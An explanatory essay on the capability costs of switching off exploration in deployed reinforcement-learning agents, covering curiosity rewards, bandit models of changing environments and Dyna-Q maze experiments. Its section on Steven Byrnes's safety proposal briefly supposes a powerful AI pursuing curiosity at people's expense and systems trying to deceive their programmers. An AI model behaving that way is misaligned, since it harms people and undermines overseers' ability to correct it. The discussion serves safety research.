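# The capability costs of stopping exploration in a deployed learning agent

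## What it means for a deployed agent to stop exploring

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that have led to more reward. Chess programs, robot arms, and the software that picks the next video on a website can all learn this way.

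*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. A transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the chance that the world then moves to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the immediate payoff. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the chance that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

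The transition rule is a fact about the world that the agent usually can't access directly. Many agents therefore learn a world model, an approximation of the rule that predicts what follows from each action. A kitchen robot's world model might predict that a glass will slide if the tray tilts. The robot can use such predictions to compare plans before acting, though their accuracy limits how good its plans can be.

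Designers usually train an agent first, often in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. Then they deploy it, meaning they put it to its intended use.

During training, an agent has to choose between exploration and exploitation. Exploring means choosing an action for the information it will yield, usually giving up some immediate reward. Exploiting means choosing whatever looks best on present knowledge. People face the same choice. Someone who has just moved to a town might explore by buying bread from a different baker each Saturday, and get some poor loaves they could have avoided by going back to the first decent shop. After a couple of months they know which baker is best and exploit that knowledge by going there every week. This works well until the favourite baker retires or a better one opens two streets away. A customer who only ever visits the favourite will learn of the retirement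 at once but may never hear of the new shop.

### Four things that can stop

Researchers in different fields write about switching off different things once an agent is competent. Control engineers switch off the randomness in a machine's movements. Some writers on AI safety propose switching off a reward for curiosity. Developers of language models stop updating the network. An operator could go much further and prevent an agent from gathering any information.

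A curiosity reward is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning itself, built into the agent and separate from its task reward. One common method rewards the agent whenever the outcome of an action differs from what its world model predicted. Quanta Magazine (2017) described an early example by Pulkit Agrawal, then at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied how built-in curiosity helps an agent learn the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent presses a button, and the figure on the screen jumps, hits a brick, drops back down and flattens an enemy. The agent was not told this would happen, and it is rewarded for the surprise. The curiosity reward is one term in the total reward, $r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{curiosity}}$, and removing it means setting $\beta$ to zero. After that, a surprise adds to the agent's reward only if it also helps with the task.

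Exploration noise is randomness in an agent's choice of actions. For a robot it typically takes the form $a = \mu(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\mu(s)$ is the controller's intended movement and $\varepsilon$ is a random disturbance whose spread engineers write as sigma. The disturbance makes the robot try slight variations on its current best movement, and training keeps the ones that turn out better. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro et al., 2024) defines "deterministic deployment" as switching this noise off in the trained policy. It describes this as common practice, motivated by the fact that real applications often need a controller that is reliable, safe and traceable. It also derives conditions under which the noise-free controller stays within a known distance of the best one available.

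There is some direct evidence that this kind of stopping does little harm to performance. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), which introduced a method for training controllers from recorded data, compared the same policies with and without noise on simulated bodies. Removing the noise rarely hurt. It helped on tasks with few joints to control, such as balancing a pole on a cart, though often only slightly. It helped much more on humanoid figures, because noise could cause a fall, which ended the attempt. But these tasks stayed the same from one attempt to the next, so a noisy controller had nothing new to discover. The comparison shows that a trained skill runs well without noise, but not what happens when conditions change, such as when the floor becomes slippery.

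Freezing the weights, which means no longer updating the network's parameters once the system is in use, is a different operation again. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually run this way, but they can still take in new information. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that store reflections, workflows or strategies from earlier attempts in a memory and copy the relevant items into the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The agent can use these items on its next task without any training. The context has limited space, however, so including one experience leaves less room for others. Other methods use the experience to update the weights while the system is in use.

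*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) draws two distinctions about LLM agents that also apply to other agents. It separates random sampling of actions from curious exploration. It also separates acting and observing the result from having a predictive component that improves because of the observation. An agent can explore without its network changing, or keep updating its network without exploring anything new.

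Finally, an agent can stop seeking information altogether, including the many kinds of information-seeking that need no curiosity reward. In instrumental information-seeking, an agent gathers information because it helps with a goal the agent already has, and gets no reward for the information itself. A person who reads a dull manual to fix a boiler is doing this. An agent that had stopped all information-seeking would not read the manual even to fix the boiler.

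These can occur separately, for example in a household robot. Suppose the robot chooses among plans by scoring each with its reward function, its movements include a little randomness, and its network updates overnight on what happened during the day. Its owner often sends it to fetch things. In each row of the table, only one thing stops.

| What stops | How the robot behaves |
|---|---|
| The curiosity reward | It walks past the new coffee machine, since examining it earns nothing. It still varies its grip a little, still updates overnight, and still opens three cupboards to find the colander its owner wants. |
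| The exploration noise | It reaches for a mug in the same way every time it stands in the same spot. It still goes over to examine the coffee machine, still searches for the colander, and still updates overnight. |
| The updating of the weights | It examines the coffee machine and searches the cupboards, and its grip still varies. It may keep a note that the colander has moved. But a better grip that it hits on by chance will not become a habit. |
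| All information-seeking | A rule forbids any action whose use is to find something out. Its grip varies, its network updates on whatever it happens to see, and a chance surprise still adds to its reward. When the colander is not on its usual hook, the errand fails. |

The bottom row describes an odd machine. A programmer can find a curiosity reward, a noise setting or an update schedule in the code and change it, but information-seeking is a pattern in the agent's behavior that can arise from several causes at once. The robot in the top row still opens cupboards because doing so helps it complete the errand. To stop that as well, its designers would have to add a prohibition and decide whether it covers glancing at a shelf on the way past.

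### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the best-known argument that a competent agent can do without a curiosity reward. He works on what he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would do the full range of things human intelligence does, using learning principles similar to those of the human brain. The argument appears in *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the third post of a series he first published in 2022 and has since revised.

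Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, starts out producing useless output and becomes competent through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. Evolution determined its contents, and one of its jobs is to send reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run vaguely similar learning algorithms but end up with different skills, largely because the signals differ. Byrnes calls the sources of these signals innate drives. Hunger is one example, whereas wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal that a person forms from innate drives and a good deal of learned knowledge.

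In an artificial system, programmers would write the steering part, including the reward function, and their choice of reward matters a great deal. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a world model and plans with it. He writes that if its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, it would produce random outputs forever.

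Byrnes thinks the reward function of a brain-like AGI will have to include a curiosity drive. He points to existing machine learning, where curiosity rewards seem essential to good performance on some problems, and to humans, who appear to have such a drive from birth. He also thinks the programmers can probably turn the drive off eventually, because he sees the need for it as "a bootstrapping issue".

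Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that already knows a lot about the world and itself, can get things done, and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It will run into questions that it cannot answer from what it knows. Byrnes claims that it probably needs no innate curiosity to pursue them, because it has learned from experience that looking for new information and surprises tends to help it make progress on problems like this one. It looks for them as a means to inventing the solar cell, and might seem as curious as ever from the outside.

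At the start of its training, the same system has none of this. It has no goal as definite as a solar cell, no idea which kinds of information are useful, and no record of past searches that paid off. Until it has learned enough to motivate itself, it needs a motive from outside, which a curiosity reward provides. Byrnes doubts that curiosity would be enough, because an undirected drive might be satisfied by the patterns in clouds, or by running a simple mathematical procedure forever. He suggests that the system may also need a built-in pull towards human language and activity, though that too might be necessary only early on.

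The argument therefore depends on the learned habit of seeking information eventually becoming good enough to replace the reward that first produced it. Byrnes says it "probably" would.

In a later post in the series, *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes makes the stronger claim that turning off the curiosity drive should eventually improve the system's capabilities. He gives no separate argument for this, but the natural one is that a curiosity reward competes with the task, because an agent rewarded for every surprise will spend some of its time on surprises that do not help with the solar cell. He wants the drive gone for safety, since a powerful system might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things that people care about far more. He also admits that he does not know when to turn it off. Programmers might wait too long, and they might have to find the right moment by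 trial and error on systems that could be trying to deceive them.

Byrnes wants to remove only the curiosity reward, which is a narrower proposal than "stop exploring" suggests. He expects information-seeking to continue, and his whole case depends on that. He also expects the system to keep learning for as long as it runs, updating both its knowledge and its learned values, so its weights would not be frozen. Evidence that agents with frozen weights fall behind therefore applies directly to many of the systems that companies now deploy, but only indirectly to Byrnes's proposal.

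Byrnes's claim is also hard to test. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the evidence has to come from game-playing agents, simulated robots, recommender systems and LLMs, all of which differ from the system he has in mind. Byrnes himself warns against inferring that future systems will follow instructions because LLMs mostly do, since the two kinds of algorithm are too different. For the same reason, evidence about exploration could mislead in either direction. A small agent that goes wrong without its curiosity reward may be too limited to have learned the habit Byrnes describes, and an LLM that searches well without one may have picked up the skill from human writing, without the bootstrapping he describes.

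### The cost of stopping

To ask what a mature agent loses, one needs something to compare it with. The capability cost of stopping is the performance that a deployed agent gives up relative to the same agent that went on exploring. Picture two copies of one agent on the day of deployment, with the same weights, the same task and the same world ahead of them. In one copy the designers make the change in question, and they leave the other alone. After $T$ steps,

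$$\text{capability cost}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{task}}\Big]_{\text{exploring}} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{task}}\Big]_{\text{stopped}}.$$

The sum includes only task reward. If it also included the curiosity reward, the exploring copy would score higher partly because of a bonus that its owner has no use for.

The capability cost of stopping can be negative, because the comparison includes what the exploring copy loses by exploring. Suppose two copies of the household robot carry laundry along the same route every day for a year. One has stopped exploring, and the other spends five minutes a week trying other routes, which adds up to 260 minutes. If the usual route was the best one all along and the house never changes, the capability cost of stopping is minus 260 minutes, meaning the copy that stopped is better off. Now suppose that after ten weeks the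 owner unlocks a door that would save two minutes a day, and the exploring copy finds it straight away. That copy saves 588 minutes over the remaining 42 weeks, so after subtracting the 260 minutes it spent exploring, the capability cost of stopping is 328 minutes. The agent and the change to it are the same in both cases, but the sign depends on whether the house changed.

Byrnes claims that the drive can be removed without harm, which implies little or no capability loss, and that removing it should eventually help, which implies a gain. A loss large enough to matter to the people who deploy these systems would count against both claims.

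Stopping exploration may make an agent less capable in three ways. The world may change while the agent's world model stays the same, so the agent plans for a house, a market or a set of users that no longer exists. The agent may also lose some plasticity, the ability to keep learning, if it sees only familiar data. This loss matters for an agent that keeps updating its weights, as Byrnes's would, but in a network with frozen weights it would go unnoticed until someone tried to retrain it. Finally, the agent may do badly in new situations that its training didn't prepare it for, where the quickest way to learn what to do is to try something and see what happens.

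## When exploration pays in fixed and changing environments

Whether the laundry robot came out ahead depended on whether its owner unlocked a door. To calculate how much change makes exploring worthwhile, researchers usually use a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. At each step, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, but never sees what the other arms would have given. A pull has no lasting consequences, so the only reason to pull an arm that looks worse is to learn about it.

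### Why exploration fades in a fixed environment

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start with a game in which an agent chooses which of two coins to toss. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. The agent knows that coin 1 lands heads with probability 0.8. Coin 2 either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which.

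The first toss of coin 2 gives an average reward of 0.5, which is 0.3 less than coin 1 gives. But half the time it reveals that coin 2 is better than coin 1 by 0.2 on every later toss. With $T$ tosses remaining, the agent's expected total reward is $0.5 + 0.9(T-1)$ if it tries coin 2 first and $0.8T$ if it never does, so trying coin 2 is better whenever $T$ is greater than 4. After that one toss the agent has nothing left to learn, so further exploration would be a waste.

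In most fixed environments the agent's uncertainty shrinks gradually. A common way to handle this is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible set of payoffs from its current beliefs and picks the arm that is best in that draw. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains why exploration then fades by itself. While the agent is unsure, its draws vary and it tries many arms, but as evidence accumulates, nearly every draw favours the same arm.

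The standard performance measure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated better policy, here one that pulls the best arm from the start. When the arms differ clearly, the best achievable regret after $T$ steps in a fixed environment grows like $\log T$, so the agent loses about as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When the arms can be arbitrarily close in average reward, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero, and Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that reaches this point as "done" with learning.

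An agent that is small relative to its world may have to keep taking in new information even when its environment is fixed. Suppose an agent must predict the next bit in a stream where each bit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability. With enough memory, it would estimate that probability and settle on a prediction rule. With only one bit of memory, it cannot store the estimate. The best it can do is remember the latest bit and predict from that, and its regret never vanishes.

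### The coin that someone keeps replacing

Kumar and colleagues then change one rule. At each step, with probability $q$, the environment swaps coin 2 for a new one. As before, the new coin is equally likely to always win or always lose. The agent knows $q$ but can't see the swaps. The first version sets $q = 0.001$, so a swap happens once every 1,000 steps on average.

Once an agent that always picks the coin with the better prospects on the next toss has seen coin 2 lose, it gives coin 2 a probability of 0.0005 of winning next time. That probability rises as a swap becomes more likely, but it never exceeds 0.5. Coin 1 always looks better, so the agent tosses it forever and earns 0.8 per step. An agent that could see whether coin 2 was currently a winner would switch to it whenever it was, which is half the time, and earn 0.9 per step.

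What can an agent do that cannot see the coin but is willing to check? Suppose that after coin 2 loses, it goes back to coin 1 and tries coin 2 again on the $n$th step. With probability $(1-q)^n$ nobody has swapped the coin by then and it is still a loser. Otherwise the latest replacement is equally likely to be either kind, so the chance that the probe finds a winner is

$$g_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-q)^n\big).$$

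If the probe wins, the agent stays with coin 2 until it loses. On average, this winning run lasts $2/q$, or 2,000 steps, because half of the swaps put in another winner. Kumar and colleagues give an average of 1,000 steps, but that is the mean time until a swap.

Now score every toss against the 0.8 that coin 1 would have paid. Each head on coin 2 gains 0.2, and each tail loses 0.8. A visit to coin 2 always ends with exactly one tail, so a visit gains $0.2 \times g_n \times 2/q - 0.8$ on average. The time from one failure to the next is $n + 2g_n/q$ steps. The average reward per step is therefore

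$$0.8 + \frac{0.4\,g_n/q - 0.8}{n + 2g_n/q}.$$

With $q = 0.001$, the net gain per step is highest when the agent probes about 130 steps after each failure. Only 6 per cent of those probes find a winner, but a winner yields so many heads that the average visit produces 122. The net gain is 23.6 over a cycle of about 252 steps, or 0.094 per step, and the agent earns about 0.894 per step in all.

Over 10,000 steps, an agent that has stopped exploring collects about 940 less reward than the prober, which collects 8,940. This difference is the capability cost defined earlier. The prober earns only 0.006 less per step than an agent with full knowledge would. About half of that shortfall comes from failed tosses, and the rest from noticing winners late.

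The timing of the probes matters fairly little, provided that they are not too frequent. An agent that probes 50 steps after each failure earns an average of 0.891, and one that waits 500 steps earns 0.887. Waiting 5,000 steps still earns 0.833, compared with 0.8 for an agent that never probes. Probing on the fourth step after each failure does no better than never probing, and probing on every second step lowers the average to 0.7.

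These figures are long-run averages. An agent near the end of its working life should explore less, because it has little time to use what it finds. In this game, a probe made 130 steps after a failure is worthwhile only if the agent has about 60 more steps to benefit from it, so an agent due for replacement in 50 steps should leave coin 2 alone. A failed probe here also wastes only one toss and does no lasting harm, which is not true of every experiment.

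Kumar and colleagues advise agents to "never stop exploring" in typical nonstationary environments, where rewards or dynamics change over time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the same advice for systems that drift. Standard Thompson sampling treats payoffs as constant, so its beliefs keep narrowing and it becomes less effective as the system moves away from those beliefs. The tutorial recommends limiting how many past observations count, so that the agent never becomes certain enough to stop exploring.

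The prober has no curiosity reward. An agent that knows $q$ and plans to maximize its reward over many steps would probe because doing so increases its total reward, so its probing is instrumental information-seeking in the sense used earlier. The other agent gets stuck at 0.8 because it looks only one toss ahead. The game is therefore evidence against giving up exploration altogether, but not against Byrnes's narrower proposal, as long as the mature agent plans well and has a roughly correct idea of how fast its world changes.

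### When the information goes stale too quickly

The same calculation also shows when probing stops being worthwhile. The longer the agent waits, the closer $g_n$ gets to one half, and the closer the gain from a visit gets to its ceiling,

$$\frac{0.2}{q} - 0.8.$$

The ceiling is 199.2 at $q = 0.001$ and falls to zero at $q = 0.25$. Because shorter waits always gain less, no schedule of probes produces a net gain at that replacement rate or any higher one.

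Up to $q = 0.4$, the agent should not leave coin 2 before it loses, because a coin that has just won still has a chance of at least 0.8 of winning again. Above 0.4, the agent should leave after one toss, but that toss wins only half the time, at an average loss of 0.3.

The table gives the best schedule at several rates. An agent that has stopped exploring earns 0.8 in every row, and one that can see coin 2 earns 0.9.

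| Chance of replacement per step ($q$) | Best time to probe after a failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 130 steps | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | about 42 steps | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | about 15 steps | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | about 15 steps | 0.808 |
| 0.25 or more | never | 0.800 |

If the coin never changes, the agent learns all it needs from one toss. As changes become more frequent, the agent should check more often, up to a point. Beyond that, the value of checking drops sharply because whatever the agent learns is out of date before it can use it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a version in which $q = 0.999$, where the best agent tosses coin 1 for the whole game. Their example is an exception to the slogan "never stop exploring". They also advise looking for information that will stay useful, and learning how the environment changes to know which information that is.

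They take the idea from Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), who call it the durability of information in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. It is how much the agent can learn about later payoffs from one it observes now. In a fixed environment, a single observation informs every future choice, but in the game with $q = 0.999$ it is nearly worthless one step later.

Thompson sampling tries an arm whenever that arm might currently be the best, regardless of how long what it learns will remain true. Liu and colleagues analyse a version of the game where coin 1 pays 99 cents on average and coin 2 is replaced with probability 0.99 at each step. Thompson sampling tosses coin 2 at least 49.5 per cent of the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss. They then add many more coins like coin 2 and make 99 per cent of the replacements losers. Some coin now always looks like a possible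 winner, so Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per toss, while an agent that always tossed coin 1 would average 99 cents.

Thompson sampling does well when the world changes slowly. In the original game with $q = 0.001$, it would return to coin 2 a little under 60 steps after a failure, on average, and earn about 0.89, close to the best possible. With $q = 0.999$, it would toss coin 2 about half the time and earn about 0.65. So an agent that has stopped exploring earns less than Thompson sampling in the slow game and comfortably more in the fast one.

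### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm, predictive sampling, that corrects the fault. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It draws one plausible sequence of all future payoffs, for every arm, from its current beliefs.
2. It works out what each arm would be expected to pay now if that future were the true one.
3. It picks the arm with the highest figure.

If someone replaces coin 2 at almost every step, the imagined future gives the agent little information about the current coin, so the agent's estimate for coin 2 stays near 0.5 whatever future it draws. Liu and colleagues show that this estimate stays between 0.245 and 0.755 in the two-coin game, always below coin 1's 0.99, so the agent always tosses coin 1. If replacement is rare, a future full of heads is strong evidence that the current coin is a winner. The estimates then vary widely between draws,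 and the agent sometimes tries coin 2. In a fixed environment, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

The coin games favour predictive sampling by construction, so simulations with smoothly drifting payoffs are a fairer test. In these, each arm's average payoff drifts around a long-run level, and a persistence parameter between 0 and 1 sets how slowly it drifts. Liu and colleagues compared predictive sampling with Thompson sampling over 1,000 steps on two-armed problems with a range of persistence values, and predictive sampling earned more in all of them. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison over 200 steps. Predictive sampling earned more by exploring less, picking the arm with the higher estimated payoff more often than Thompson sampling did, and its lead in reward was larger where information became outdated faster.

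Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that resembles one whose designers let it stop exploring. It ran Thompson sampling on the assumption that payoffs never change. The comparison included predictive sampling and three algorithms designed for changing environments. In the first problem, two similar arms drifted at the same moderate speed. Most of the algorithms designed for change beat the agent that assumed fixed payoffs. Predictive sampling earned the most and explored the least.

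In the second problem, one arm had a higher long-run payoff (0.65) but changed very quickly, while the other had a lower one (0.55) and changed slowly. The agent that assumed a fixed environment explored least, and its use of the slow arm fell towards zero. Although the slow arm was worse on average, its payoff sometimes stayed above 0.65 for long stretches, and predictive sampling earned the most reward because it chose the slow arm more often during them. The three other algorithms designed for change kept choosing the slow arm at a high rate whether or not its payoff was high.

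However, the experimenters gave predictive sampling the rate at which each arm drifted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm depends on prior knowledge of the environment, which can be difficult to supply. They also describe a case it handles badly, in which an arm's payoff is redrawn at regular intervals and the agent observes it without noise. Predictive sampling explores that arm at nearly the same rate however long the intervals are. Liu and colleagues conclude that durability still lacks a rigorous definition.

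### When actions have lasting consequences

In a bandit, a bad pull affects only one step, but most agents worth deploying act in settings where one action determines which situation they face next. Kumar and colleagues tested exploration in a small world of this kind, with ten states and three actions, where the only reward came from reaching a particular goal state. At every step, each action in each state had a small, separate chance of having its consequences redrawn at random, so a route that had led to the goal might later lead somewhere else.

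Their agent used a variant of Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run payoff of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken. The variant, called optimistic Q-learning, also adds a small constant $\zeta$ to every estimate at every step:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + \zeta \quad \text{for every action not just taken.}$$

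The estimated value of a neglected action therefore rises until it exceeds that of the usual choice. The agent then tries the action and corrects the estimate. The boost works much like a curiosity reward for actions the agent hasn't taken lately, except that it raises the agent's estimates rather than its reward.

Kumar and colleagues tested a range of values for $\zeta$ in two versions of the world that changed at different rates. The best value was higher in the world that changed faster but, to their surprise, the best learning rate was the same in both. The higher value of $\zeta$ agrees with the upper rows of the table, where more frequent change calls for more frequent checks. It doesn't conflict with the success of predictive sampling, which explores less where information expires too fast to be useful. In the small world, the consequences had only a small probability of changing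 at each step, so a route could stay rewarding for some time after the agent found it.

Two worlds are thin evidence for a general rule, and the experiment didn't include an agent that had stopped exploring. In a fixed environment, designers usually shrink the boost and the learning rate towards zero so the agent settles on the best behaviour. Kumar and colleagues argue that in a changing world this would make the agent correct its estimates ever more slowly, until the world changed many times between useful corrections. The argument is sound for their objective, average reward over an infinite life, in which rewards from any finite period don't count. For an agent that will run for six months before its developers replace it, the reward lost early on to exploring counts too.

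### A bound for a limited amount of change

The coin game assumes the agent knows the rule by which its world changes. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) asked what an agent can guarantee if it knows only a limit on the total amount of change. They measure the change at each step by the largest change in any arm's average payoff, and the sum of these over the agent's life of $T$ steps may not exceed a variation budget $V_T$. An arm that jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 uses 0.5 of the budget, and so does one that drifts the same distance over a year.

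They measure regret against an oracle that always pulls whichever arm is best at that moment. For $K$ arms, the smallest regret that any agent can guarantee is of the order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of $K$. If the budget stays fixed while the agent's life gets longer, regret per step still shrinks to zero, but more slowly than in a fixed environment. An agent has to run eight times as long to halve it, compared with four times as long under the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

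The proof that no agent can do better uses an environment that is divided into batches. In each batch, one arm, chosen afresh at random, is slightly better than the rest. The advantage is too small for the agent to reliably find the better arm before the batch ends, and what it learns in one batch doesn't help in the next. To show that the rate is achievable, Besbes and colleagues restart a standard exploring algorithm at regular intervals, erasing what it has learned so that it has to explore again. The intervals are shorter when the budget allows more change.

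In their simulations with two arms and a fixed budget of 3, regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, compared with a predicted exponent of 0.67. When the budget grew as the square root of $T$, the measured exponent was 0.92 and the predicted exponent was 0.83. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that algorithms can also achieve the best possible order of regret without wiping the memory, either by using only a sliding window of recent observations or by giving old observations less weight.

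If an agent stops exploring, a single change in its environment can make its total loss arbitrarily large, given enough time. Suppose it has settled on an arm with a reward of 0.5, and another arm later rises from 0.4 to 0.9, which uses 0.5 of the budget. The agent never pulls the other arm, so it loses 0.4 on every step from then on. Its regret grows in proportion to $T$, while an agent that keeps exploring can guarantee the slower rate above.

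But the bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how much reward an agent loses by stopping exploration in a particular environment. If the only change in the agent's lifetime affects an arm that stays inferior, the agent that stopped loses nothing. An agent that keeps exploring still loses reward on its checks, and an algorithm that restarts on a fixed schedule keeps losing reward this way after the budget is used up.

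The bound is also of little use when the environment never stops changing. In the coin game, coin 2 switches between winning and losing with probability $q/2$ at each step, so the total amount of change grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the guaranteed regret. At $q = 0.001$, the prober loses 0.006 per step against the oracle, and the agent that has stopped exploring loses 0.1. Both agents' total losses grow linearly, so comparing growth rates doesn't show that the prober does far better. Liu and colleagues make a similar observation about changing environments in general and recommend comparing agents by their average regret per step.

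The choice of oracle can also mislead. As Liu and colleagues point out, the bound of Besbes and colleagues gets larger as $q$ rises towards 1. This doesn't show that exploring matters most in fast-changing worlds, because the bound is measured against an oracle that can see which kind of coin is on the table, and no real agent can. Liu and colleagues propose a more modest comparison, with an observer that has seen the past payoffs of every arm but not the present state of any. When $q$ is near 1, that observer also sticks to coin 1. Even this observer has an advantage over a real agent, since it sees the results of tosses it didn't make. At $q = 0.3$ it would earn 0.825, while an agent that learns only from its own tosses cannot earn more than 0.8. An agent that has stopped exploring then has a regret of 0.1 per step against the oracle and 0.025 against the observer, but its capability cost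 is zero, because exploring would not have earned it more.

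## How a world model goes out of date

In the coin game, an agent that gives up on coin 2 keeps acting on a belief that was true when it last checked. An agent with a world model holds many such beliefs, about every action it might take in every situation. The model is stale when some of its predictions were accurate when the agent learned them but are now wrong because the world has changed. The error may be local, as when a household robot's model is right about every room except the kitchen, where someone has moved the table.

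The agent finds out about a change if it affects the situations the agent usually meets or the actions it usually takes in them, because its predictions then fail during ordinary work. In the bakery example, the favourite baker's retirement is such a change. Changes outside the agent's routine, such as the new shop, cause no failed predictions because the agent would have to depart from that routine to encounter them.

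The agent is more likely to correct an error in its model if the error makes an action look better than it is, because planning then leads the agent to take that action and see the result. If the model is too pessimistic about an action, planning leads the agent to avoid the one action that would reveal the mistake.

### Planning from a learned model

The classic demonstration comes from Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a short paper from around 1990. It describes Dyna, a family of agents that learn a world model while they act and use it to plan. One member, Dyna-Q, keeps two tables. The first holds the estimates $Q(s,a)$ that Q-learning uses. The second is the world model, which lists the reward and the next situation that followed when the agent last took that action there. At each step, the agent does the following:

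1. It takes the action with the highest $Q$ value in its current situation $s$.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$.
3. It corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken:
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$
4. It writes $r$ and $s'$ into the model's entry for that situation and action.
5. It picks a situation and an action at random, looks up what the model predicts, and applies step 3 to the prediction as if it had just happened. It repeats this several times.

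In the formula, $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the bracketed term is the difference between the payoff the agent now expects and the payoff it expected before. Step 5 is the planning, which spreads the effect of a reward backwards through the table, so that squares far from the goal get sensible values without the agent having to walk through them again. In a related system with 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent generally followed the best route through a small maze by its fourth trip.

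Dyna-Q's model table doesn't record the age or confidence of its entries, so Dyna-Q treats an entry from 3,000 steps ago the same as one from the last step.

### The blocked route and the opened shortcut

Sutton tested what happens when the maze changes. The agent moves one square at a time from a start to a goal on the far side of a barrier. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. No other move earns a reward. Every agent took ten imagined steps for each real step.

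In the blocking maze, a short route leads past the right-hand end of the barrier. After 1,000 steps, when the agents have usually learned this route, the experimenter closes it and opens a longer one on the left. Dyna-Q stops earning reward. When the agent tries to pass through the old gap, it hits a wall, and step 4 overwrites the faulty entry in its model. Planning then lowers the values of the squares leading there, and the agent wanders behind the barrier until it finds the new opening. Over 50 runs, it reliably found the new route after about 800 steps.

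But detecting a failure doesn't guarantee recovery. The sister system, which stores its habits in a separate table from its payoff estimates, earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000 steps.

The shortcut maze starts with only a long route, around the left of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenter opens a shorter route on the right and leaves the long one unchanged. Dyna-Q keeps earning reward at the same rate and never switches, because its model still contains a wall where the gap now is. More planning can't help, because every simulated step uses that same outdated model, in which the long route is still the best one.

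Adding randomness to the agent's choices would hardly help either. Suppose it took a random action one time in ten, with four directions to choose from, and needed five steps in a row against its usual choice to reach the gap. Each of those steps would have a 1 in 40 chance, so the agent would take all five on about 1 in 100 million attempts.

The opened shortcut is therefore the harder case, although it looks harmless. Suppose that the long route in both mazes takes 16 steps and the short one takes 10. In the blocking maze, the agent goes 800 steps without reward and loses about 50 trips to the goal, and then the loss stops. An agent that misses the shortcut loses about 37 trips in every 1,000 steps for as long as it runs. After about 1,300 steps it has lost more than the blocked agent, and its own records don't show the loss.

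### A bonus for neglected actions

One agent did find the shortcut. Dyna-Q+ counts the steps, $\tau$, since it last tried each action in each situation. When it plans, it replaces the reward in the model's prediction with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. An action that the agent has neglected for 400 steps has twice the bonus of one it has neglected for 100. As with optimistic Q-learning, the agent eventually goes to look. If the wall is still there, $\tau$ returns to zero for that action and the bonus has to build up again.

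The bonus has to be part of planning, because step 5 then spreads it backwards, so an untested action ten squares away raises the value of every square on the way to it. Weatherwax (2005) tested a simpler agent on the shortcut maze, using the bonus only to choose among the actions immediately available. That agent didn't find the new route, probably because such a bonus can draw it one square aside but gives it no plan for a long detour.

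Dyna-Q+ also learned the first route faster than Dyna-Q in both mazes, since the bonus helps an agent that knows nothing yet. Sutton reports that its later exploring made its rate of reward slightly lower before the shortcut opened, and that in an unchanging maze it would eventually fall behind Dyna-Q. *Worksheet 9* (2019), from a university course, asks students why its early lead over Dyna-Q narrows, and the natural answer is that these repeated checks reduce its reward. Sutton suggests a further learning process that would adjust the size of the bonus to how much the world varies.

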